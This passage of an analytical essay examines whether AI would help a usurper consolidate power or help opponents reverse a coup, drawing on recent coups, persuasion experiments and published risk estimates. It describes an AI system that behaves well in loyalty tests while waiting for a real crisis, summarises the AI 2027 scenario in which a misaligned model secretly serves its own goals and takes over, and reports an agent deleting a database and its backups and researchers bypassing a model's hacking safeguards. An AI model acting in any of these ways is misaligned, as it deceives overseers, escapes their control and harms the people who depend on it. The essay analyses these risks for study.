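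Kwak also credits the crowd and hesitant soldiers. Staff piled up furniture to block the doors, and a party spokesperson grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked him whether he was ashamed. Some of the troops sent to seize the election commission's computers drove slowly or stopped at rest areas, and others ate noodles in a convenience store. The deputy head of the intelligence service refused to help arrest politicians. The national police chief testified that he had ignored a general's request to track the politicians' locations.

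Better AI could have saved the opposition very little time. Lee was already calling people to the Assembly 16 minutes after the declaration, and the vote came at 159 minutes. Lawmakers spent most of the time in between travelling across Seoul, getting past the police and opening a formal session, which they would still have had to do if an AI system had sent the call within seconds.

Yoon could have gained much more from AI. An AI system connected to the phone companies' records could have located the dozen or so politicians on the arrest list within minutes, without relying on the police chief who ignored the request. Robots that followed orders would not have stopped to eat, as some soldiers did. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, and a court sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026. Those outcomes depended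 on several people in the chain of command doing less than they were told that night.

### What ordinary tools did in Nepal and Belarus

In Nepal, online organizing helped bring down a government in two days. On 4 September 2025, the government ordered the blocking of 26 social media platforms that had not registered with the authorities, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp. Young people were already angry about corruption and about politicians' children showing off their wealth online. They organized on TikTok, which had registered, and on other platforms they reached through VPNs, services that route traffic through another country. On 8 September they filled the streets of Kathmandu, and police shot dead 19 people across the country. The government lifted the ban that night. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day, as protesters set fire to the parliament building.

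The protesters then used Discord, a chat service, to discuss who should lead the country. The main server had more than 100,000 members. They favoured a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, who took office as interim prime minister on 12 September after talks between the protesters' representatives, the president and the army.

Little of this needed AI, since chat groups, videos and VPNs were enough. Oli had come to power lawfully, so the case is evidence about how fast opposition can form rather than about resisting a usurper. It suggests that a clumsy attempt to silence people can bring them together, because the ban gave millions of users the same grievance on the same day. The army's choice to take over security in the capital and negotiate, instead of fighting to keep Oli in office, was decisive here too.

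AI had a clearer role in Belarus, where masked riot police beat protesters after Alexander Lukashenko claimed victory in the disputed presidential election of August 2020. In September, Andrew Maximov, a Belarusian software developer living in Los Angeles, published a video showing how facial recognition could identify officers from the visible parts of their faces. Around the same time, the opposition channel Nexta published the names of more than 1,000 police officers, which hackers had obtained.

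The leaked list probably exposed many more officers than the facial recognition did. Maximov's video demonstrated the method on a few faces, and it isn't clear how many identifications followed. A stolen personnel file contains an officer's name, rank and often address, so no one has to guess who the officer is. AI could add a link between a particular officer and a particular beating.

Lukashenko stayed in power. Identifying officers may deter some of them, but it can also give them a reason to keep the ruler in place, because a policeman whose neighbours know what he did has more to fear from a change of government.

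### How well AI persuades

Either side might also use AI to win people over. The largest comparison of AI with human experts at persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AI systems and human persuaders argued for British policies in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The members of the public they talked to rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after.

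Champion debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing, moved the ratings 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its advantage seemed to come from quantity. AI wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accuracy made little difference to how persuasive the claims were, and people were poor at spotting false ones.

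In a test with real money, AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence out of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. Exiles could use AI in the same way to raise money for strikers.

After five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Even a brief change of mind can be enough for a new ruler, or for the people resisting one, if an officer has to choose a side that night. Over a three-year consolidation period, either side would have to keep persuading people.

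People also have to agree to the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used a normal chatbot, and the third used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

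So secretly slanting the country's chatbots would probably gain a ruler little in the first months. Opponents could persuade more people by arguing openly, but only those willing to talk, and the officers they most need might be afraid to reply. If 10,000 officers agreed to a 14-minute conversation each, human organizers would need more than 2,300 hours to talk to them all, while AI could do it in one evening.

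Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence outside studies that anyone has yet turned these abilities into political influence, even though every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects real-world influence to be harder to achieve.

Another limitation is that the experiments measured people's opinions of a policy, whereas a coup, in Singh's account, depends on which side commanders expect other commanders to join. False news, such as a report that the plot has failed, might work better than political argument because it doesn't have to change an officer's politics. There is some evidence that AI can persuade people of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had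 nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially, and a later correction could reverse the effect of the false arguments.

Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. Such refusals would hinder a plotter who needed to invent a victory, but they also give power to whoever decides what the model refuses. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of an argument use the same few models, the companies behind them could tilt the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A ruler who controlled such a company could make its model refuse to help anyone plan a protest.

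### Who controls the networks and the models

A correction is useless if it can't reach anyone. On 8 January 2026, as protests spread across Iran, the government cut off almost all internet access and disrupted phone calls. Security forces did much of their killing of protesters that night and the next, and even rough estimates of the dead took weeks to emerge. Some people got messages out through smuggled Starlink satellite terminals, but the authorities jammed the signals and searched for the dishes. The government cut the internet again when the war with the United States and Israel began at the end of February.

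Iranians who relied on an AI model hosted abroad lost access to it when the internet was shut down, but those who had downloaded a model could keep using it. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best closed ones, but nobody can switch them off remotely. A doctor could ask one how to treat a gunshot wound with kitchen supplies. An organizer could have it write a leaflet, but would still need a way to distribute it. Apps that pass messages from phone to phone over Bluetooth can help, but only where enough people nearby are using them.

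The largest open models are also hard to run at home. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its network) needs about 500 gigabytes of memory even when compressed to four bits per parameter, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Opponents would have to use a smaller, weaker model or find a university or company with a suitable server, which the police could also find.

Rose Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she expects the best models to stay with companies and states, and rich organizations to turn money into AI work much more easily than other people can. The ruler's extra computing power may matter less than that suggests, because the ruler also has more work to do. A ruler who monitors 50 million people has to process their messages and movements every day, while a few hundred organizers might need only a few good plans a week.

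A usurper's control over AI models also depends on the country. A usurper in Kathmandu or Minsk would have no authority over an AI company in California, which might even refuse to serve the new government, but one in Washington or Beijing could order the country's own companies to cut off the opposition. Partly for this reason, 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States.

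Shutting down networks hurts the ruler as well. Shops can't take card payments, businesses lose customers, and officials lose access to any AI they depend on that runs in a distant data centre. The more of the state a ruler had automated, the more a full shutdown would disrupt it, unless the government had a separate network. A ruler with good AI might not need a full shutdown. Software that could sort messages by meaning could block only calls to gather at parliament and leave banking and other traffic alone, and people might take longer to notice this than a full shutdown.

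### Strikes when AI can do the work

Strikes have sometimes defeated a coup within days. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, took over Berlin with the help of rebel troops. The elected government fled, and its supporters called a general strike that stopped trams, gas and electricity. Many officials refused to follow Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and he gave up after four days.

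Kapp could have used the AI of late 2026 to draft his decrees without the ministries, and might have been able to make payments if he had the central bank's passwords. AI would have been much less help in running the trams. A modern power station needs fewer workers than one in 1920, and its control room runs largely on software. AI might therefore keep the power on for a while, but eventually something would break and a person would have to fix it.

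Hadshar thinks manual work might become more valuable before it becomes less valuable, because it is harder to automate. If so, strikes by office workers, such as the lawyers and university teachers who challenged Acheampong, would lose force first. Electricians, dockers and lorry drivers might have more leverage than before, until robots could replace them too. In the meantime, a ruler would have to win over fewer workers and could afford to pay them well.

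Hadshar argues that strikes and uprisings stop working under full automation. This is convincing, especially for a state that gets most of its money from AI companies rather than taxpayers, but a new ruler may be years away from full automation.

An AI system that replaced strikers and kept offices open would limit the economic damage of a strike, but the strike would still show how many people oppose the ruler. When a whole city stays at home, each opponent can see from the empty streets how many others there are, and so can soldiers.

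### Which side gains more

The best argument that AI would help the opposition is that the opposition has less to do. A new ruler has to take control of ministries, courts and barracks, and each of those jobs needs data, passwords and legal authority before AI can help. Opponents only have to keep the ruler from finishing. They can also start using a new model the day it comes out, while the United Arab Emirates took seven months after announcing its automation target to approve a strategy. Millions of people would be looking for the ruler's weak points, and one good idea from any of them could be enough to stop the takeover.

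However, AI helps most with tasks that are slow because they take a lot of skilled work. Many of the ruler's tasks are like this, such as reading files, watching streets and running offices. In Seoul, the opposition's message was already reaching everyone within minutes. Travelling, building trust and finding the courage to go first remained slow, and AI helps little with those. Much of the opposition's strength also comes from people refusing to help the ruler, as the case of South Korea's national police chief illustrates, and a ruler with AI can need fewer people's help.

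AI seems to favor the ruler more when the new government controls the networks and has machines that can replace reluctant staff. In the first hours it may have neither, so AI could well help the opposition more then. But a short advantage has to be very large to make up for a long disadvantage. Suppose a new ruler without AI faces a reversal rate of 0.3 a year for three years, which gives a 59 percent chance of removal over that period. Now suppose AI helps opponents in the first month and then helps the ruler, cutting the rate to 0.1 a year for the other 35 months. To keep the overall chance at 59 percent, opponents would need about a 46 percent chance of winning in the first month, compared with 2.5 percent without AI.

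## What could keep consolidation slow

That calculation assumed AI would start to favour the ruler after one month. If the ruler needed two years to get the systems working, a reversal rate of 0.3 a year would give opponents a 45 percent chance of success in those two years alone. Several causes of delay affect most consolidation tasks at once, and more capable AI would remove only some of these causes.

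### The people who run the machines

In *The AI Autocrat*, an October 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, Gunitsky and Schneier argue that a dictator who automates the state still depends on people, though fewer of them. Engineers and data scientists have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and their work is too technical for the ruler to check. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes chose the next one.

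These engineers can shape what the ruler sees, because they decide which threats the system flags and how it presents them. When Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries marched on Moscow in June 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might instead rely on software that sorts intercepted messages and camera feeds. An engineer who had made a deal with a challenger could delay the alerts by a few hours, or make a recognition system fail on the day the challenger acted. Engineers would also find it easier to plot than Singh's officers did, because ten people who share an office can learn one another's views without having to contact other barracks.

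Gunitsky's main evidence that rulers already worry about losing technical workers comes from Russia. IT specialists began leaving the country after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the government tried to keep them with favours instead of threats. It let tech workers defer conscription, exempted their companies from taxes and subsidized their mortgages. When Putin ordered a mobilization that September, IT workers got waivers. The policy covered far more people than any surveillance system needs because, Gunitsky argues, a government can't know in advance which engineers it will need and can't train new ones quickly.

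But Russia's banks, phone companies and weapons factories also needed programmers, so economic need alone could explain the waivers. The waivers show that engineers were hard to replace in 2022, but not that they had any political leverage over Putin. The betrayal in Gunitsky's example is hypothetical.

But AI could also do the engineers' work. Davidson and colleagues describe a company that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction, and they think a coup leader could eventually replace even close allies. Gunitsky doesn't expect AI systems to run themselves in the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced in the summer of 2026 that they soon would. Developments inside AI companies favour the researcher's view. By August 2026, AI agents were already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, and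 keeping a surveillance system running is probably easier.

Technicians would still have to replace failed chips and cooling pumps. They could break the system, but they would be much less able than a software engineer to deceive the ruler without anyone noticing.

More capable AI would probably remove most of a ruler's dependence on engineers, and might do so before it could replace soldiers. The handover could still take months, because the engineers hold the passwords, know about undocumented faults, and would realize that they were training their replacement. In the meantime, a ruler could have two teams check each other, or have a second AI system compare the raw camera feeds with the reports. Dependence on engineers delays consolidation only if some of them might help the opposition, so a ruler whose engineers are loyal or well paid could depend on them for decades and still be secure.

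### Suppliers abroad

Most autocracies can't build the best AI systems themselves, so they will have to rent them. Foreigners will then control the systems that protect these regimes, as Gunitsky points out, and a foreign government may be able to give those foreigners orders.

The United States showed in June 2026 how fast such an order can work. On 9 June Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, it received a directive to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality,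 so it shut both models off for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company trained a new filter to block the method. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

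So a government could take away a model with one letter, and getting the controls lifted took 18 days even though the company cooperated. A usurper whom Washington disliked could wait much longer. But most users would have lost little. Anthropic's other models stayed on, and its tests showed that several of them, and rival models, could find the same software flaws that had caused the alarm. A ruler who lost the newest model could fall back on an older one or on a model that engineers had already downloaded. Losing a supplier would do the most damage to a government that had built its systems around one company's model, and switching could take months, since even the Pentagon gave itself six months to drop Anthropic.

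The United Arab Emirates depends on American companies for data centers and chips as well as models. Its largest AI project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 will build the first gigawatt, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), an announcement on the president's website. The campus's computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and approved providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). In return for American chips, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China, the most obvious alternative supplier.

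A usurper in Abu Dhabi who seized a data center might need months to get everything running again. Soldiers could take the building with its chips, and engineers could load an open-weight model onto the chips, but the usurper would lose the operators, the spare parts and the newest models.

Foreign suppliers could also speed up consolidation. Gunitsky notes that rulers have long hired foreign guards because such guards have few local ties. Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American security contractor, Erik Prince, half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. A new ruler backed by a friendly great power might get a monitoring system and the staff to run it within weeks, without having to trust any local engineers.

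Better AI would not end a ruler's dependence on foreign suppliers, and might increase it for a while if the newest models could do much more than the ones the ruler already had. A usurper in Washington or Beijing would have far less reason to fear this dependence, because the main AI companies there are domestic.

### Factories, robots and electricity

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that an autocrat who can see everything still needs people to enforce orders, and that those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Robots could eventually replace them, but someone would have to build the robots first.

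A country of 50 million people might have 150,000 police officers. A robot that worked around the clock could cover the hours of about four officers, so a ruler would need 37,500 robots to replace them all, assuming robots that can do police work exist. If the stock doubled twice a year, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, the time needed would depend mostly on how many robots the country already had:

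| Robots on the day of the seizure | Time to reach 37,500 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4 years and 3 months |
| 1,000 | 2 years and 7 months |
| 10,000 | 11 months |

If sanctions or strikes halved the growth rate, these times would double. A ruler could save much of that time by replacing only the units that guard the capital and doing without most ordinary police work. The ruler could also import robots. At 100 to a lorry, 37,500 robots would fill only 375 lorries, so transport would cause delays mainly if drivers refused to work, opponents held the roads, or neighbours closed the border.

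Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it may seem if the country already has a large data centre. The first part of the Abu Dhabi project is supposed to supply 200 megawatts. If each chip and its cooling took 2 kilowatts, that would power 100,000 chips, and if each chip could run ten AI agents, a million agents could work at once. On these rough figures, one site could probably run an administration large enough for most countries.

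Building such a site takes longer. Work on the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026. In *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, the research group Epoch AI expects an American site that was under construction in 2026 to hold the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a standard AI chip, by the end of 2028. Electricity can be as hard to find as chips. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Few new rulers could find that much spare electricity in their first year.

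Data centres are also easy to find and hard to defend. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Officials now expect to spread most of the Abu Dhabi campus over several sites, and are considering putting the most sensitive computers inside mountains. Domestic opponents are unlikely to have missiles, but a few electricians could cut a site's power, which would cause more disruption if the ruler ran more of the state from that site.

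AI can help design factories and plan construction, but it can't do much to shorten the time concrete takes to set or a manufacturer takes to deliver a transformer. Physical work should go much faster once robots can build factories and other robots with little human help, but a ruler who seized power before then would probably have to wait years for a large robot force.

### Old records and slow offices

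Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people and organizations to change how they work so they can make use of it. The last step tends to be the slowest. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged factories around electric power and workers had learned new ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

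The evidence since then is mixed. In June 2026 Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier reported that the US government had listed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI, 70 percent more than in the last year of the Biden administration (Schneier 2026, *Essays*). That total doesn't measure how much work AI does, since a chatbot that drafts letters and a system that decides asylum claims would each count as one use. In August they still thought it would take "years if not decades" to integrate AI into people's lives, businesses and governments. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, according to Gunitsky, but that was a claim about what was possible, not a report of progress.

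Work inside AI companies has changed much faster, but their staff understand the technology and have strong reasons to use it. Staff in a tax office may lack both the understanding and the incentive.

How far Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to a usurper depends on why adoption is slow. A hospital takes years to test a system because a mistake could kill a patient and bring a lawsuit. Someone who has just overthrown the government might skip the tests and ignore the lawsuits. China's health codes show how fast a government can make people use a simple system. But a usurper also has reasons to avoid mistakes. Barath Raghavan and Schneier describe an AI agent that ran into a problem during a routine task in April 2026 and deleted a company's database and all its backups. If the same thing happened to an army's payroll a month after a coup, the ruler might lose power before fixing it.

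Incompatible records could also slow consolidation. AI can quickly write software to convert one ministry's files into another's format, but it can't always tell which file is right when they disagree. In a country of 50 million, conflicting entries for 2 percent of the population would put the address, pension or identity of a million people in doubt. A ruler could accept many of those errors when looking for opponents, but stopping a million pensions would create new opponents. AI could telephone most of these people within days to ask for the correct details, although some would lie and others wouldn't answer.

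Joining a country's main databases would probably take months, and more capable AI could shorten that a good deal. Replacing most office work would take years. More capable AI would speed that up too, but by less than one would expect from its abilities alone, because officials would still have to hand over the work.

### What the ruler can't hand over

The ruler's limited time could slow consolidation even if everything else were automated. Someone who works 14 hours a day and spends ten minutes on each decision can make 84 decisions a day. If the government's AI systems made a million decisions a day and referred one in a thousand to the ruler, the ruler would face 1,000 referrals, about twelve times as many as they could handle. A model of the ruler's preferences, like the one Rozenshtein describes, could answer most of them. But the hardest decisions in the first months are about whom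 to trust with weapons, passwords and money, and delegating those creates another potential threat to the ruler.

The ruler also needs accurate information. In 2022 Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in Foreign Affairs that AI can weaken autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted by MediaPost). For instance, a new ruler might believe that lawyers are more dangerous than engineers, when a tenth of each group is hostile. If police investigate 900 lawyers and 100 engineers, they will find 90 hostile lawyers and 10 hostile engineers. An AI system trained only on the number of hostile people found in each group will rate lawyers as nine times as dangerous and send police to investigate more of them.

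A capable AI system would notice that the police had investigated nine times as many lawyers, so this error should become rarer. AI also has no career to protect, so it could give the ruler bad news that an official would hide. But this helps only if the ruler wants to hear it. A ruler who retrains any system that contradicts them will soon have one that agrees with them, and may not realize this until the engineers revolt.

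Rivals inside the ruling group are probably a longer-lasting problem, since coups caused about two thirds of the falls from power in Svolik's count. An article in Fortune (2026) describes how economic reform can provoke these rivals. Opening an economy can empower business owners or opposition leaders who later force their way into government, so party officials and officers may see reform as a threat. If these officials and officers are strong enough to stage a coup, a dictator needs to keep their support.

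Automation threatens the same people more directly, because it could make them unnecessary. If Davidson and colleagues are right that a ruler could eventually replace even close allies, those allies can foresee it too. They would do best to act before the machines are ready, for the same reason that Powell's stronger side fights before it weakens. Chinese officers already have reason to consider this. Their military's newspaper has promised for years that AI can't replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks that promise may no longer hold.

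Command of the AI systems is also hard for a junta to share. If five members each control a fifth of the systems, any of them may be able to start a counter-coup. If one leader holds all the control codes, the other four have a strong reason to seize them, and every urgent decision has to wait for that leader. A president who carries out an executive coup has less of this problem, because the army and the civil service already answer to one person.

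Finally, the ruler may doubt whether the AI is loyal, and testing would only partly resolve that doubt. Running 3,000 simulated tests might take an afternoon and would have a 95 percent chance of exposing a system that disobeyed in one case out of a thousand. But a disloyal system could behave well in simulations and wait for a real crisis, and real crises are too rare to use as tests.

A cautious ruler would keep people in charge of the most important weapons until there were better tests of the AI's loyalty, and so would stay vulnerable to those people for longer than a reckless ruler who deployed the AI at once. More capable AI wouldn't remove the doubt about its loyalty and could increase it, since it would be better at hiding its aims. I expect most new rulers would deploy the AI anyway if they thought their generals were about to remove them, because a likely, imminent coup would worry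 them more than a possible betrayal by the AI.

### Provinces, courts and foreign money

A ruler can hold the capital without controlling the country. The Spanish generals who rebelled in July 1936 failed in Madrid and Barcelona, and needed almost three years of civil war to take the whole country. The United States has fifty governors and roughly 18,000 police forces and sheriff's offices. A president who controlled every federal robot would still have to deal with any governors or local forces that refused to cooperate. AI could help with surveillance and planning, but the president couldn't send robots to hundreds of distant towns until factories had built them. But most local leaders might give in once they thought resistance was hopeless, and the delay could then be only a few weeks.

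Courts can deny a ruler legal authority, but they depend on others to enforce their decisions. Fiji's military commander, Frank Bainimarama, seized power in December 2006. More than two years later, on 9 April 2009, the Court of Appeal ruled that his government was unlawful. The next day the president abolished the constitution and dismissed all the judges, and Bainimarama was back as prime minister about two days after the ruling. He won an election in 2014 and stayed in office until 2022. The ruling might have mattered more if the army had been looking for a reason to change sides.

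AI couldn't make an unlawful government lawful. It could draft a new constitution overnight and handle the courts' paperwork without the judges, but the ruler would still need officials and soldiers to accept the result.

A ruler doesn't need foreign governments' approval to finish consolidating power, but those governments can still help domestic opponents by withholding money or recognition. After soldiers took power in Niger in July 2023, neighbouring countries closed their borders and froze the country's assets, and Nigeria cut off the electricity that had met most of Niger's needs. The neighbours lifted most of these sanctions seven months later, with the junta still in power. The Taliban lost access to about $7 billion in Afghan reserves held in the United States. They had controlled nearly all of Afghanistan for almost four years before Russia became the first country to formally recognize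 their government, in July 2025.

These cases suggest that non-recognition alone rarely keeps a ruler from becoming secure. Rulers who gave in early would be easy to overlook, though, so the cases may understate what pressure can do. A ban on chips or AI services could hurt an automated state more than a diplomatic snub would, and more capable AI would not replace the chips. But a ruler with large domestic revenues from AI would need foreign loans less.

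### How long each delay might last

The lengths in this table are judgements and assume AI somewhat better than the best of late 2026. The periods overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. For example, a ruler can build robots while joining databases, but can't safely dismiss the human army until the robots work and have passed the ruler's tests.

| Cause of delay | Tasks affected | Likely length | What would remove it |
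|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on engineers | All tasks that use AI, especially detecting new organizing | Months to two years | AI that maintains itself and that the ruler trusts |
| Foreign suppliers of AI | All tasks that use AI | Days with a replacement ready, about six months without one, years if chips run out | Domestic suppliers, or downloaded models and enough chips |
| Lack of data centres and power | Securing the administration, detecting new organizing | One to three years, or almost none where a large site exists | Existing sites that the ruler can take over and protect |
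| Lack of robots | Neutralizing opponents, securing the security forces | One to four years once suitable robots exist | A large stock of robots before the seizure |
| Incompatible records | Identifying opponents, securing the administration | Weeks to months, longer for paper files | Joined databases, or AI that can resolve conflicts between them |
| Slow adoption in offices | Securing the administration | Several years for most office work | A government that has already automated itself |
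| The ruler's attention and information | All five | Lasts throughout, but AI could reduce it | AI that reports honestly, and a ruler who listens |
| Rivals in the ruling group | Securing the security forces | Often years | Sole command of an automated army |
| Doubt about the AI's loyalty | Securing the administration and the security forces | As long as the ruler chooses to wait | Reliable tests for hidden aims |
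| Resistance in the regions | Neutralizing opponents, securing the administration and the security forces | Weeks if local leaders give in, years if they fight | Enough loyal forces to hold distant towns |
| Hostile courts | Securing the administration | Days to months if the army backs the ruler | Soldiers and officials who ignore the courts |
| Foreign pressure | Mainly securing the administration | Months to years, but often not decisive | Another foreign backer, or enough income at home |

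## Published estimates of how long resistance stays possible

The lengths in that table concern separate causes of delay. A forecast of the whole consolidation period would be more useful, but there seems to be no well-known estimate of it in months or years. Published forecasts mostly concern what comes before or after this period. Some give the chance that a small group takes control at all, and others concern how long a regime could last once nobody can remove it.

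### Numbers that sound like an answer

The forum post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* presents a simulation in which the "intervention window" closes around 2027. This window is the time left to prevent power from concentrating, through public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure. It is not an estimate of how long people could resist a usurper, and the date would be the same whether a later usurper needed a month or ten years to become secure.

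Other estimates combine the chance that a totalitarian government arises with the chance that it lasts. In an overview of stable totalitarianism, 80,000 Hours quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. That figure alone doesn't show whether Caplan thought such a government was unlikely to arise or unlikely to last.

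### The chance that a small group takes control

Stefan Torges's *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), written for Forethought's newsletter, gives the most detailed recent estimate of the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, at about 23 percent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem in time, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

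Torges groups the routes by who takes control. The leader of an autocracy could overtake the democracies in AI, for example by stealing their models, sabotaging their projects, or investing more and adopting AI faster. The leader of a democracy could team up with a leading AI company. Torges considers these two routes the most likely and gives the autocratic one a 2 to 10 percent chance. The routes for company leaders add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which can see the company growing too powerful and stop it. The leaders of the most powerful states could also make a deal to share control.

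Torges set a range for each route, using both gut estimates and a small quantitative model that takes more detailed gut estimates as inputs, then added the midpoints to get the total. Adding the routes is reasonable because only one group can end up in control of the future, so no two routes can both succeed. Using the midpoints is more debatable. The midpoint of 2 to 10 percent is 6 percent, but someone who thinks 2 to 4 percent is as likely as 4 to 8 percent would have an average closer to 5. If the other ranges are similarly wide, averaging them the same way would lower the total to about 19 percent. Torges also says the total could reasonably be a few points lower.

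Almost every route depends on Torges's estimate of a 70 percent chance that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of an edge to dominate everyone else. Halving that estimate to 35 percent would halve most of the 23 percent total. The total also assumes that superintelligence is developed this century and that developers solve alignment in time. A reader who thought the first was 80 percent likely, and the second 50 percent likely if the first happened, would multiply 23 percent by 0.4 and get about 9 percent, leaving aside takeovers if either assumption fails.

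Torges counts a group as in control only if no one can remove it. The 23 percent figure therefore excludes groups that seize power and then lose it, and it would be the same whether the successful groups took a week or thirty years to become secure. In the largest autocratic route, which makes up about a quarter of the total, the leader already rules at home and doesn't need to seize power there. That route therefore can't be used to estimate how long a coup stays reversible.

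Davidson's estimate is closer to the subject because it concerns coups. When asked, he put the risk of one at 10 percent over the next 30 years, compared with perhaps 2 percent without AI, according to the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He expects the risk to be greatest around the time AI becomes extremely powerful. His estimate is of the chance that someone seizes power, so a coup that collapsed after six months would presumably count.

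Davidson's 10 percent is for a coup and Torges's 23 percent is for the whole world, including foreign autocrats, so the two estimates are compatible. They are connected because Davidson and colleagues think the best way to take over the world might be to stage a coup in the United States first. Both authors write for Forethought, and Torges took many of the mechanisms from Davidson's work, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people who had worked separately.

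### The time until resistance is hopeless

Estimates may be lacking partly because so few people study the subject. In Hadshar's profile, 80,000 Hours counts a few dozen people at a handful of organizations working on AI-driven concentration of power. Their remarks about timing also imply different lengths of time. Davidson's comment that the hard work is done once everyone recognizes the new order suggests days or weeks, while his Ghanaian example suggests years.

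A scenario implies an estimate of how long resistance stays possible if it gives dates for both the seizure of power and secure control. The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), has two endings.

| Scenario | Seizure of power | Secure control | Implied time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, "race" ending | Late 2027, in secret | Mid-2030 at the latest | At most about two and a half years |
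| *AI 2027*, "slowdown" ending | No usurper takes over the United States | Does not apply | None |
| Nathan Reeves | After 2030, no exact date | Not described | None |

In the race ending, an AI takes over rather than a person. An AI company's best model has goals its developers don't share, and it designs its successor to serve those goals instead of the company's. The successor then spends years making itself useful to governments and building up a robot economy. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. It had probably become impossible to stop well before that, so resistance stays possible for at most two and a half years. The takeover is hidden for all of this time, and the public period is close to zero.

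A human usurper would probably find it harder to keep the secret for as long, and would need living subjects afterwards. But they could also start with advantages the AI lacked, such as legal command of the army. So the race ending is only a loose guide to how long a coup by people would stay reversible.

In the slowdown ending, a committee of officials and company leaders keeps control of AI that does what they want. Around 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless coup against the party that has ruled since 1949. The coup succeeds because the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress the protests. The scenario illustrates how AI could make a long-established government vulnerable again, but it doesn't show how fast a new ruler could become secure.

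Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. They drew on trends, wargames and expert feedback. The gap between 2027 and 2030 is therefore what seemed plausible to them as they wrote, not a calculated forecast of consolidation. They have since explained that, when they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI and their median dates were somewhat later. A later start would move both dates in the table but needn't change the time between them.

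### How long a secure regime could last

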